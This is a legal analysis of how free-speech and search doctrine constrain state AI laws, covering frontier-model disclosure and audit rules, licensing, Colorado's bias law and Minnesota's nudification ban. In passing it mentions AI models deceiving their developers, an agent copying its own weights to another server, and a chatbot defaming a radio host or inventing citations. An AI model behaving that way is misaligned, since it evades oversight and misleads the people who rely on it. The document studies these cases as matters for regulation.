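| Publish a safety framework | *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which left room for disclosure of existing policies | Moderate |
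| Send an agency summaries of risk from internal use | *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Moderate |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The SB 261 ruling | Fairly high |
| Show users a state-written warning about AI risk (hypothetical) | The glyphosate decision and the Colorado injunction | High |

A developer challenging the published documents would start with the term "catastrophic risk", which the state chose and defined. To discuss how it assesses that risk, a developer has to accept, at least for the sake of argument, that its product might contribute to more than 50 deaths. Some researchers and executives think such scenarios are far-fetched, and the subject has become political. The developer would say that the state is making it join that debate using the state's vocabulary, as California did with "radicalization". It would add that the documents are mostly about danger to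 the public, so they tell customers little about what they are buying. If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, and the state would have to explain why it could not test the models and publish its own conclusions.

The definition of catastrophic risk gives the developer another argument. It includes a model giving someone expert-level help with a weapon, and a chatbot gives that help in words. The developer could argue that the state is making it judge and suppress dangerous speech, as in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

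The state would answer that mass death is a physical harm, whereas the California children's law dealt with what children might read. The frontier laws also exclude risks from information already publicly available in a similar form, which makes it harder to accuse the state of suppressing ideas. Several leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, so for them the duty largely means disclosing an existing policy. The state does not tell developers what level of risk to find, so a developer that considers catastrophe very unlikely may say so and explain why it set its thresholds where it did.

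I think the state has the better argument on frameworks, though the SB 261 decision makes this less certain than it was a year ago.

The published risk summaries are harder to defend because they report a developer's conclusions about danger as well as its procedures. The state's best argument is that each summary describes an assessment the developer has already done under its own framework. The summary is therefore partly a record of past events, like a drug maker's explanation of last year's price increase.

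### A company's own plan and the state's questions

A New York law requires social media companies to publish a policy on how they will respond to reports of "hateful conduct". Eugene Volokh, a law professor who runs a blog, challenged it. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit thought the law would probably be constitutional if a company could comply by publishing its general moderation policy, whatever that policy was, but probably unconstitutional if the company had to adopt the state's definition of hateful conduct. The court asked New York's highest court which reading was right, and the answer may decide the case.

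SB 53 falls between those readings. It lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but it only requires developers to describe how they approach each one. Developers choose their own tests, thresholds and precautions. If an agency later issued a form asking developers to rate each model's catastrophic risk as low, medium or high, the duty would look much more like the Texas book ratings. New York's new AI office would be wise to avoid such a form.

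A disclosure rule can be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge even if companies choose the wording, as Colorado's was. But Colorado required platforms to warn users repeatedly that the service might harm them, whereas a safety framework is a document on a website that a developer can use to argue that its models are safe.

### Reports that only an agency sees

A duty to report to an agency is usually safer from constitutional challenge than a duty to publish, but confidentiality does not remove the constitutional problem. The child-risk reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* were confidential, and the court still applied strict scrutiny. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), a freedom of association case, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors, even though he was supposed to keep them secret.

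Confidentiality can weaken one of the state's arguments. The Ninth Circuit treats many disclosures as commercial speech because they inform buyers, which a secret report does not do. This matters most for summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, since those models may not be for sale. The state would have to persuade a court that such summaries are routine regulatory paperwork, an argument that Judge Koh left open in the Oregon case.

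Incident reports fit that description best. A developer that reports the theft of a model is stating what happened and when, much as an airline reports an accident. Reporting that a model deceived its developer takes more judgment, because the developer must decide whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. But that report also starts from a specific event, and officials need prompt notice to respond to it, which they could not get from a publicity campaign.

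### Redrafting a risk-assessment clause

Suppose a state passes this clause: "Every developer shall publish its assessment of catastrophic risk to society from its models."

The clause would probably fail. It covers all models, including those not for sale, and it concerns society at large, so a court could easily find that it does not regulate commercial speech. The assessment is a prediction on a disputed subject, which rules out Zauderer review. Under strict scrutiny, the state could show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. But it could not easily show that publishing every developer's opinion would prevent such deaths, or that it needed those opinions when it could instead collect test results and write its own assessment.

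The first repair is to replace the prediction with facts about a product:

> A developer shall publish, for each model it offers to the public, a list of the tests it ran before release to measure whether the model could help a user carry out a cyberattack. The list shall give the date and overall result of each test.

The developer now reports what it did and what it measured. The state can also explain why customers would want the information, since a business that builds its own service on the model has good reason to care whether strangers could use that service to attack someone. The clause avoids the problem in the conflict-minerals case because a developer that ran no tests does not have to say so in words the state chose.

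A list of scores says little about how the developer used them, so the state could add a second sentence:

> If the developer used a written standard to decide whether to release the model, it shall publish that standard and state whether the model met it.

This recovers some of the judgment that the original clause sought, but the standard belongs to the developer. The state does not say what the standard should be or describe any model as a catastrophic risk. A developer could still object that a standard contains opinions. The state would reply that it is asking for an existing policy, which the Ninth Circuit suggested was permissible in *X Corp.*

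The last addition moves the sensitive details to an agency and makes the state speak for itself:

> The developer must send the full test reports to the Office of AI Safety, which must keep them confidential. The Office may publish its own assessment of the risk under its own name. The developer may add any explanation to the information it publishes.

The state can now warn the public as strongly as it likes without using the developer's website, and the developer can say so if it disagrees. The legislature should also record evidence that business customers would use the published results, because a court may well apply the Central Hudson test.

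Under the redraft, a developer that runs no tests has nothing to list, so one that expects embarrassing results has a reason not to test. To solve that problem, the state would have to require the tests themselves, not just more disclosure.

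## Testing, audit and licensing rules

A state that wants evidence about models, and not just developers' opinions of them, can require a developer to run tests, let an outside auditor examine its work, give results to an agency, or get permission before releasing a model. Only the permission requirement stops a developer from releasing what it likes. No appeals court has ruled on any of these duties for AI models, so the ratings below are estimates.

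| Duty | Where it exists | Main constitutional objection | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run safety tests | Indirectly in the three frontier laws, which make large developers follow their own frameworks | Weak, unless the test grades opinions | Low |
| Let an outside auditor in | Illinois, from 2028 | Unreasonable search | Low |
| Hand results to an agency | The three frontier laws, for summaries of risk from internal use | Compelled speech | Low for measurements, moderate for judgments about risk |
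| Wait for permission before release | None of the three frontier laws | Prior restraint | High if release counts as publication, much lower if it does not |

### Running tests and handing over results

The law requires carmakers to crash-test cars and drug companies to run trials, and courts treat those duties as regulation of conduct. Rational-basis review should also apply to a duty to test language models. A developer could object that this testing is speech because it consists of typing questions and reading answers, but the duty does not require the company to tell anyone anything.

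None of the frontier laws requires every developer to run a particular test. A large developer that has promised to check whether each model can help with biological weapons breaks the law if it skips the check, but one that has promised few tests in its framework only has to run those few. A legislature could require a particular test by statute, with little constitutional risk if the test measures what a model can do.

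Requiring a company to hand over test results is a form of compelled speech, and the legal risk depends on how much judgment the report requires. If a model completed 14 of 40 simulated break-ins, reporting that number would be like reporting the costs and revenues that Oregon may demand from drug makers. Requiring the company to say whether the remaining risk is acceptable would be closer to the child-risk reporting requirement that the Ninth Circuit blocked even though the reports were confidential.

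### Illinois's outside auditor

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the yearly independent audit in SB 315 as a move from documenting safety processes to showing that they are "actually operating as intended".

To keep the auditor independent, the act, as passed by the Illinois General Assembly, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the findings. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published with redactions. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

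*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audit confirms whether companies meet "their own standards". This makes the audit easier to defend in court, because the auditor does not have to give an opinion on how dangerous a model is. It also makes the audit less useful for safety, because a developer that ran every test it promised could pass even if the tests were poor. The center adds that New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

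The main speech problem with the audit rule is that the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its own website, so it may have to publish an outside auditor's criticism of itself. In the rule's defense, public companies already publish their financial auditors' opinions, and whether a developer kept its promises is mostly a question of fact. But the developer must also send the redacted report to the state, which could publish it. A court that applied a stricter test than Zauderer review would ask why Illinois doesn't publish the report itself. Moving publication to the agency's website would remove most of this legal risk.

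### What the Fourth Amendment requires of inspections

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business premises and records as well as homes. The leading modern case on inspecting records is the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, vehicles and payment details, and to show the records to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. Motel operators and a lodging association brought a facial challenge and won.

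The Court objected that a hotel owner had no chance to ask a neutral decisionmaker to review a demand for records before facing a penalty for refusing it. An officer could search the same hotel ten times a day, and the owner could resist only by risking arrest. The Court did not question the duty to keep records, and it thought the problem was easy to fix. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without suspecting a violation, and the business can ask a judge to cancel it. Federal agencies already had about 335 separate powers to issue such subpoenas.

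Los Angeles also relied on an exception for "closely regulated" industries, which the government may inspect without a warrant or prior review. The Court said it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Even in those industries, the government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion about whom they search and when. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, reads the 5–4 decision as narrowing the exception.

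A state would be unwise to rely on that exception for AI, because it depends partly on a history of government oversight, and California's frontier law took effect only in January 2026. The state could still argue that frontier models pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", which the Court said hotels do not.

A safer inspection power would work as follows:

1. The agency sends a written demand that identifies the records it wants and why.
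2. The developer can object to a judge, including an administrative law judge, and no penalty accrues while the objection is pending.
3. If officials fear that someone will destroy evidence, they get a warrant without notifying the developer first.
4. The statute sets a regular schedule or criteria for choosing whom to inspect.

The Fourth Amendment can apply even when a private auditor does the inspection. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules, although it upheld the tests. A developer could therefore argue that Illinois is searching its files through the auditor. But the developer chooses the auditor and sets the security rules, and the state receives only a redacted report. The attorney general must also sue to collect a penalty for a missing audit, so a judge would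 hear the developer's objections before the developer paid anything. A developer that refuses an audit and loses in court could still owe up to $1 million for the first violation, which is the rule's remaining weakness. Illinois could fix this by letting developers contest a request before risking a penalty.

### Making a company prove a safety claim

In *Pearson*, the D.C. Circuit told the FDA to consider disclaimers before banning health claims on supplements. Twenty years later, in *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. Food & Drug Administration* (2019), the same court let the FDA require e-cigarette companies to prove a safety claim before using it to sell a product.

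The 2009 Tobacco Control Act requires FDA authorization for new tobacco products. To sell one as less harmful than others, a company must generally also show the FDA that the product will significantly reduce harm to individual users and benefit the health of the whole population, including people who do not use tobacco. In 2016 the FDA applied the Act to e-cigarettes. An industry group and Nicopure, which made and distributed e-cigarettes, argued that they had a right to make truthful statements, such as that a product contained no tar, without this review.

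Judge Cornelia Pillard rejected the argument on two grounds. First, the FDA may use a seller's claims to decide which rules apply to a product. A copper bracelet, for example, is jewelry unless someone sells it as a cure for arthritis. On this view, the company breaks the law by selling an unreviewed product for a particular use, and its advertisement is evidence of that use. The First Circuit later relied on similar reasoning in *Facteau* to uphold convictions over a medical device.

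Pillard also reasoned that the review would pass the Central Hudson test even if it burdened speech. The companies suggested disclaimers instead, but Congress had found that smokers misread claims of lower risk even with disclaimers beside them. Many had believed that "light" and "low tar" cigarettes were healthier. The companies also suggested that the FDA could punish false claims after sales began. Pillard answered that this would make the agency investigate products that the manufacturers knew far better, and that by then some customers would already be addicted.

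In *Nicopure Labs, LLC v. FDA* (2019), the Washington Legal Foundation objects that the trial judge upheld the rule despite calling it a "clear restriction on truthful and non-misleading speech". On appeal, Judge Pillard avoided that problem by treating a claim as potentially misleading until the company showed how consumers understood it.

A state could use parts of this reasoning against an AI developer. The developer knows its model better than any agency does, and an ordinary customer might take "passed our cyberattack tests" to mean that the model is safe in general. But Congress had decades of evidence about deceptive tobacco marketing and failed disclaimers, and no state has comparable evidence about AI safety claims, although a state could start by testing how customers understand them. The FDA was also reviewing the products themselves, while none of the frontier laws requires approval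 of a model. *Nicopure* makes a rule on unproven safety claims more defensible than the drug cases alone suggest, but the rule would still be substantially exposed to challenge.

### Licensing and prior restraint

E-cigarette companies had to prove that their claims were true before they could use them. A film censor has the opposite burden. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater in 1962 without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have licensed the film but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the licensing system lacked three safeguards:

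- The censor must prove that the film is unprotected. Maryland made the exhibitor go to court and persuade the judges that it was protected.
- Any ban before a court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation. Maryland's ban could last as long as the litigation did.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly. Maryland guaranteed no deadline.

Three years later, in *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Chicago's administrative process was too long because it allowed 50 to 57 days before any court case began. In other cases, courts have required definite standards for licensing, because an official who can refuse a license for any reason can refuse it over the applicant's views.

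A law might give a state office 90 days to decide whether a new model is "safe for society". If courts treat releasing a model like showing a film, that law fails because it sets no real standard, takes too long and leaves it to the developer to sue. A better law would name the dangerous abilities and the tests for them, set a short deadline, and let the developer release the model if the office had not gone to court by then. The office would have to prove the danger to a judge. If courts instead treat releasing a model like selling an e-cigarette, the state can put the burden of proof on the developer and take longer to decide.

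A court might answer that question differently for weights and for a service. A developer that posts weights online lets anyone copy and study them, which resembles publication. The source-code rulings in *Bernstein* and *Junger* give it a respectable argument that posting weights is speech, though people don't read weights the way programmers read code. A company that runs a model on its own servers sells continuing access, can monitor customers and can withdraw the service. The *Nicopure* court rejected the argument that free e-cigarette samples are speech because trying a product informs the customer. By the same reasoning, access to a model is not speech merely because users learn from it. But a model, unlike an e-cigarette, produces text, so users could still claim a right to receive what it writes.

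Regulators have the strongest practical reason to review a model before release when its developer plans to post the weights, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. But posting weights is also the form of release that most resembles publication, so the developer's claim to be a publisher is strongest there. That claim is weaker for a hosted service, although the state also has to explain why it could not wait and suspend the service if something went wrong.

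### Mark and Scher's case for licensing

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are fairly optimistic about licensing. They consider a system, modelled on federal approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, in which developers need permission to train a model, release its weights or offer access to it. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which they compare to machine-readable object code.

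They still advise legislators to assume that a court will treat licensing as a prior restraint, and so to set clear standards, provide for prompt decisions and judicial review, and require the government to justify a refusal. They go too far in adding that a license aimed only at the time, place or manner of speech needs no such safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court excused a content-neutral permit system for park events from the *Freedman* procedures but still required adequate standards and effective judicial review.

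Mark and Scher argue that safety tests look for conduct such as scheming or seeking power, so a court might treat them as content-neutral. They concede that checking for bioweapon instructions probably requires judging the content of text, which would lead to strict scrutiny. To defend such checks, they rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The Court did not require the government to prove that an attack was imminent.

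*Holder* helps a state show that preventing future violence is a compelling interest. But the Court stressed that the law covered help given to, or coordinated with, particular foreign groups and left people free to speak independently, and a developer that posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with a terrorist group. The comparison with object code is also less secure than suggested, because the *Bernstein* panel expressly declined to decide whether object code is speech.

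According to the paper, classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend than licensing. To stop publication of research, the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A federal judge accepted such a claim in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. If comparable weights were already online, a developer could similarly argue that an order blocking a model would serve little purpose.

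Mark and Scher expect slow agency procedure to be the biggest obstacle to licensing. Delay is also a constitutional problem, because *Freedman* requires licensing decisions to be prompt. Officials can watch a film in an afternoon, but thorough testing of a model may take weeks. A court might therefore allow more time, but a state could avoid the issue by making developers do most of the testing before they apply.

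### Challenges so far, and federal proposals

No one appears to have sued yet over SB 315's audit requirement. An industry group has sued Illinois, but over new taxes on digital advertising and social media (Law360, *Lawsuits Challenge New Ill. Taxes On Digital Ads, Social Media*). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed SB 315 before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). A court might consider a challenge premature, since no developer needs an auditor before 2028.

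Illinois's filing requirement could also become a license in practice. A large developer that operates without a current filing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, and the filing must contain "all the information required by the Agency". If officials used that phrase to demand proof of safety and rejected filings they found unconvincing, developers would need their approval to operate without having any of the *Freedman* safeguards.

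Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing program before deployment and to supply code, training data and weights on request. Developers that deployed a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill is easier to defend than a full license because developers would have to participate before release but would not need a passing score. But under *Patel*, a developer would need a way to contest a demand for its weights before the daily penalty began.

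Federal export controls can already work like a license. According to Zimmermann, the government imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards. The encryption cases of the 1990s arose from the same kind of control, so a developer that wanted to publish its weights would already have an argument against such controls.

### When a test becomes a speech rule

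Testing rules can regulate speech through their criteria for passing, even though running a test is conduct. Defenders often say these rules are safe because they govern conduct, but courts look past such labels, as the Supreme Court did when New York described its ban on the word "surcharge" as price regulation. A test grades opinions if it checks whether a chatbot's answers about immigration are balanced, unlike one that checks whether an agent can break into a computer, which measures an action. If a model must pass the immigration test before release, the developer has to change any answers that fail, and the state has dictated what the model says without writing an explicit output rule.

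Many tests fall between these extremes. A test that asks a model how to make a nerve agent examines text, but the state's concern is whether that text would help someone make the weapon. A test for "misinformation" is harder to defend because officials would have to decide which answers are true on disputed subjects.

Developers could also challenge a test that never mentions opinions. Mark and Scher note that training a model to write insecure code has sometimes made it malicious in unrelated conversations, and that safety training can worsen political bias. A developer might argue that retraining its model to pass a cyberattack test would change what the model says about politics. This argument is weak if the effect is accidental, since the *O'Brien* standard allows incidental burdens on speech. It would be stronger if the developer had evidence of a large change and the state had ignored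 an alternative test that would avoid that change.

A legislature can avoid most of these disputes by basing test scores on results that do not depend on the views a model expresses, such as whether an agent copied its weights to another server. If the legislature also wants to measure political slant, it can pay researchers to test models already on sale and publish the findings under the state's name.

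## Rules on what a model may produce

An output rule openly controls a chatbot's answers, while a test that grades the chatbot's opinions influences them indirectly. Officials must examine what a model produced to tell whether it complied with an output rule. If a court treats that output as speech, the rule is content-based and normally faces strict scrutiny.

A state can try to avoid that test by arguing that the output is not speech, a question the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* left open. It can also try to show that the output belongs to one of the few kinds of speech the First Amendment does not protect.

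### What a state may ban outright

The Supreme Court keeps the list of unprotected speech short. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the federal government defended a ban on videos of animal cruelty by asking judges to weigh the value of the speech against its harm. The Court called that approach "startling and dangerous" and said that exceptions come from long tradition. A year later, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. A legislature therefore cannot create a new exception for "harmful AI content". It has to fit its rule into an existing one:

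- Fraud is a knowing lie about something important, told to mislead someone who then relies on it. California's AB 489, which bars AI products from implying that they hold a medical license, is close to this exception.
- Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. A public figure must also prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the risk.
- Obscenity is sexual material that appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Ordinary nudity does not qualify.
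- Child sexual abuse material is unprotected because making it harms real children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court held that the exception does not cover realistic images of children who do not exist, unless the images are obscene.
- Speech integral to a crime includes soliciting a murder or helping someone carry one out.

Several of these exceptions depend on what the speaker knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply when a machine wrote the words. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025, partly because he could not show that the company had been careless, let alone that it knew about the statement.

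A state cannot drop the requirement of fault. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking an obscene book even if they did not know its contents. The Court reasoned that a bookseller facing that risk would sell only the books he had read. An AI developer cannot check every answer in advance either, so a similar rule would give it a reason to block far more than the law forbids.

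The state also may not favor one viewpoint within an unprotected category of speech. Although it can ban defamation, for example, it cannot ban only defamation of the governor's party.

### Colorado's law on biased decisions

Colorado's SB 24-205 shows that it can be hard to tell an output rule from ordinary business regulation. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 despite what he called "reservations". According to News From The States, it set anti-discrimination rules for businesses that use AI in decisions about loans, jobs, insurance and school admissions. Developers of these "high-risk" systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which could include unintended differences in results between groups. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The legislature had postponed its start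 to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

xAI sued Attorney General Philip Weiser on April 9, 2026. It alleged that the law would force it to change how it trains Grok and what Grok says, so that developers had to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). According to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*, the complaint said that xAI would have to "abandon its disinterested pursuit of truth" and promote Colorado's ideology, particularly on racial justice. The company also brought claims about interstate commerce, vague wording and equal protection, which Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists. It supported its case with criticism of the law from Colorado's own Democrats, including Weiser,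 the man it was suing.

The complaint was more persuasive about some uses of Grok than others. If a bank uses a model to score loan applicants, the score is part of a decision to lend or refuse, and states have regulated discrimination in such decisions for decades. Those laws still apply when an employer rejects someone in words. If the law in the complaint is read as regulating decisions in the same way, it would have applied to a general chatbot only when someone used it to make an important decision.

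But one of the statute's exemptions gave xAI a better argument. A chatbot that answers questions did not count as high-risk if its developer had a policy prohibiting "discriminatory or harmful" content. A developer could argue that Colorado was offering it lighter regulation in return for restricting lawful opinions. xAI could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court barred Colorado from using its anti-discrimination law to make a designer create wedding websites with a message she opposed. That precedent would be hard to apply to a credit score, but it fits a chatbot's answer about affirmative action quite well.

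### The Justice Department joins, and Colorado replaces the law

On April 24 the U.S. Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. According to LawFuel, this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. The department based its argument on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, not on free speech. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional differences between racial and other groups but exempted discrimination meant to advance what the department's announcement called "diversity". It argued that a company could comply only by treating people differently because of race or sex.

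That claim is stronger against the diversity exemption than against the rest of the law. The exemption openly allowed some unequal treatment, and the Supreme Court has been very suspicious of such exceptions since it ended race-conscious university admissions in 2023. The department's reasoning against the rest of the law would cast doubt on federal employment law, which has held employers responsible for unintended racial disparities since 1971. A developer can also reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race, for example by removing a question unrelated to the job.

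No judge had to resolve any of this. On the day the department intervened, all three parties asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because the legislature might rewrite the law. In the motion, quoted by StateScoop, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce SB 24-205 "or any legislation replacing or amending" it until he had finished writing regulations. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause three days later. He protected companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

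The legislature then passed a narrower law, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed it on May 14. EPIC, the privacy group, noted that the new law removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which could make some or all of the claims moot, leaving nothing in them for a court to decide.

In five weeks, xAI saw the law frozen and replaced without any court deciding whether it was constitutional. The lawsuit was only partly responsible. Colorado's politicians had been trying to revise SB 24-205 ever since they passed it, and a working group had published a replacement three weeks before xAI sued. *xAI v. Weiser* is also not a precedent against laws on AI bias, because all it offers to cite is a complaint and a joint motion.

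### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's ban on AI nudification addresses a harm that draws far more sympathy. In February 2026, three women told a legislative committee that a man they trusted had used AI to turn ordinary photographs of them into pornography. He had done the same to more than 80 women. Lawmakers also received an estimate that a new image tool on a prominent social media site had produced about three million realistic sexual images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) attributes those images to Grok. The legislature passed the ban with one dissenting vote out of 198.

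The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture or video. Nudifying means adding an intimate body part not shown in the original, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the identifiable person depicted. The law exempts software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill from the user. Victims can sue for up to three times their losses plus punitive damages, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

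xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It did not defend fake nudes. Its own rules prohibit them, and it agreed that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading them. Its complaint was that the law covers lawful pictures too, and that a company can owe half a million dollars because one user got past its filters. The federal government filed a statement of interest on August 18. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that it took no position on an injunction but argued that the Minnesota law reaches further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

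Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's AI nudification law on September 4. He wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", and that a company in real danger would have sued sooner. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) points out that he did not say whether the law was constitutional. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, requires separate proof of irreparable harm even in speech cases, so Frank could deny the injunction without deciding the First Amendment question.

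The Eighth Circuit nevertheless put the law on hold on October 2 while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It is a modest sign in xAI's favour, because judges normally consider a party's chance of winning before granting such an order, but it does not show which argument persuaded them.

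### Whether Minnesota bans a tool or a picture

The case will probably depend on whether the law regulates what software does or what a picture shows. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that Grok's image generator is a tool and that xAI expresses nothing by offering it. In the state's view, any speech belongs to the users, and xAI cannot represent users whose conduct it forbids and whom it has sued. The state compares the generator to lock picks, which nobody treats as expression just because a thief could use them to break into a bookstore. It also relies on *Corley*, the case about software that unlocked DVDs, and on a 2026 decision in which the Third Circuit declined to treat code for 3D-printed guns as expressive.

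The comparison with *Corley* does not quite work, because the DVD program did the same thing whatever film was on the disc. A court deciding whether Grok has nudified a photograph must look at the finished picture and ask which body part it shows and how realistic it is. The law is therefore content-based on its face, and the Eighth Circuit will probably apply strict scrutiny if it reaches the question. The argument about users is stronger. But xAI may not need to speak for people who make fake pornography, since it can object on behalf of users whose lawful pictures its filters would have to block.

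The law could survive strict scrutiny. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's highest court applied that test and upheld the state's ban on "revenge porn", the sharing of someone's private sexual images without consent. Similarly, in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had pasted a child's face onto a picture of adults having sex. The court did not treat the picture as unprotected speech, but it found the government's interest in protecting the child strong enough to justify the conviction. *Casillas* is more useful to the state as evidence that a carefully drafted law on intimate images can pass strict scrutiny than for the point the state's brief cites it for, that such images are unprotected, which the court did not hold.

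The nudification law is less careful than the one in *Casillas*, which required intent and made exceptions for purposes such as news and medicine. xAI has identified several gaps:

- The law has no exception for consent. Minnesota replies that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That does not help a patient who wants to preview the result of breast surgery.
- The definition of an intimate part comes from a criminal statute that includes the inner thigh and the breast of any human being. A picture of a politician in swimming trunks might qualify.
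- A company is liable whether or not it took precautions. The state says xAI knows very well what its users do, since it reported more than 70,000 cases to the national center for missing children in 2026. Those reports also suggest that xAI catches a good deal of misuse, and the law gives it no credit for that.

Minnesota's answers on satire conflict. It says a fake picture of a shirtless politician is acceptable if someone makes it with Photoshop instead of an automatic tool. It then says the law "fully exempts parody and satire" because nobody would believe such a picture. A realistic image can be satirical, and readers may understand the joke only from the caption.

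xAI also argues that milder laws already exist. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Minnesota compares this to setting out buckets instead of fixing the leak. It points out that more than half of victims do not know who made the images, so they have nobody to sue or report. This is the best part of the state's case, because a less restrictive alternative matters under strict scrutiny only if it works about as well.

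The company's weakest point is its evidence. It gave the court one declaration and one policy document, and did not estimate how many lawful pictures the ban would stop. After *Moody v. NetChoice*, that gap can defeat a facial challenge. The company's claim of hardship is also weaker because it admits that it can switch the feature off selectively. Ticong (2026) also reports, in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, that Grok had changed in Minnesota before Frank ruled.

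Minnesota could easily fix most of these gaps with a law that covered only sexual images made without consent and punished companies that knew of a problem or failed to take reasonable precautions. Such a law would stop nearly everything the three women described.

### Election deepfakes

California fared much worse with its rules on political deepfakes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, published a fake campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed AB 2839. The law let candidates, officials and ordinary viewers sue over deceptive election content that could harm a candidate's reputation or chances. It allowed parody if the video carried a label in letters as large as its biggest text.

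Kohls sued the day Newsom signed the bill. Two weeks later, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Criticism of politicians has the strongest protection the First Amendment offers, even when it is false, and the state had not shown why rebuttals and existing defamation law were inadequate. The required parody label would have filled Kohls's whole screen. Mendez struck the law down in August 2025. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove such videos, but because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what users post.

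Minnesota's election-deepfake law is narrower. Under it, a person commits a crime by spreading a realistic fake close to an election if they know or recklessly ignore that it is fake, lack the depicted person's consent and intend to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged the law in 2024. The trial judge refused an injunction in January 2025. She held that Kohls had no standing, because nobody could reasonably take his labelled parodies for real recordings, and that Franson had waited too long. She also excluded a declaration from the state's expert on AI and misinformation because it cited nonexistent articles generated by a chatbot.

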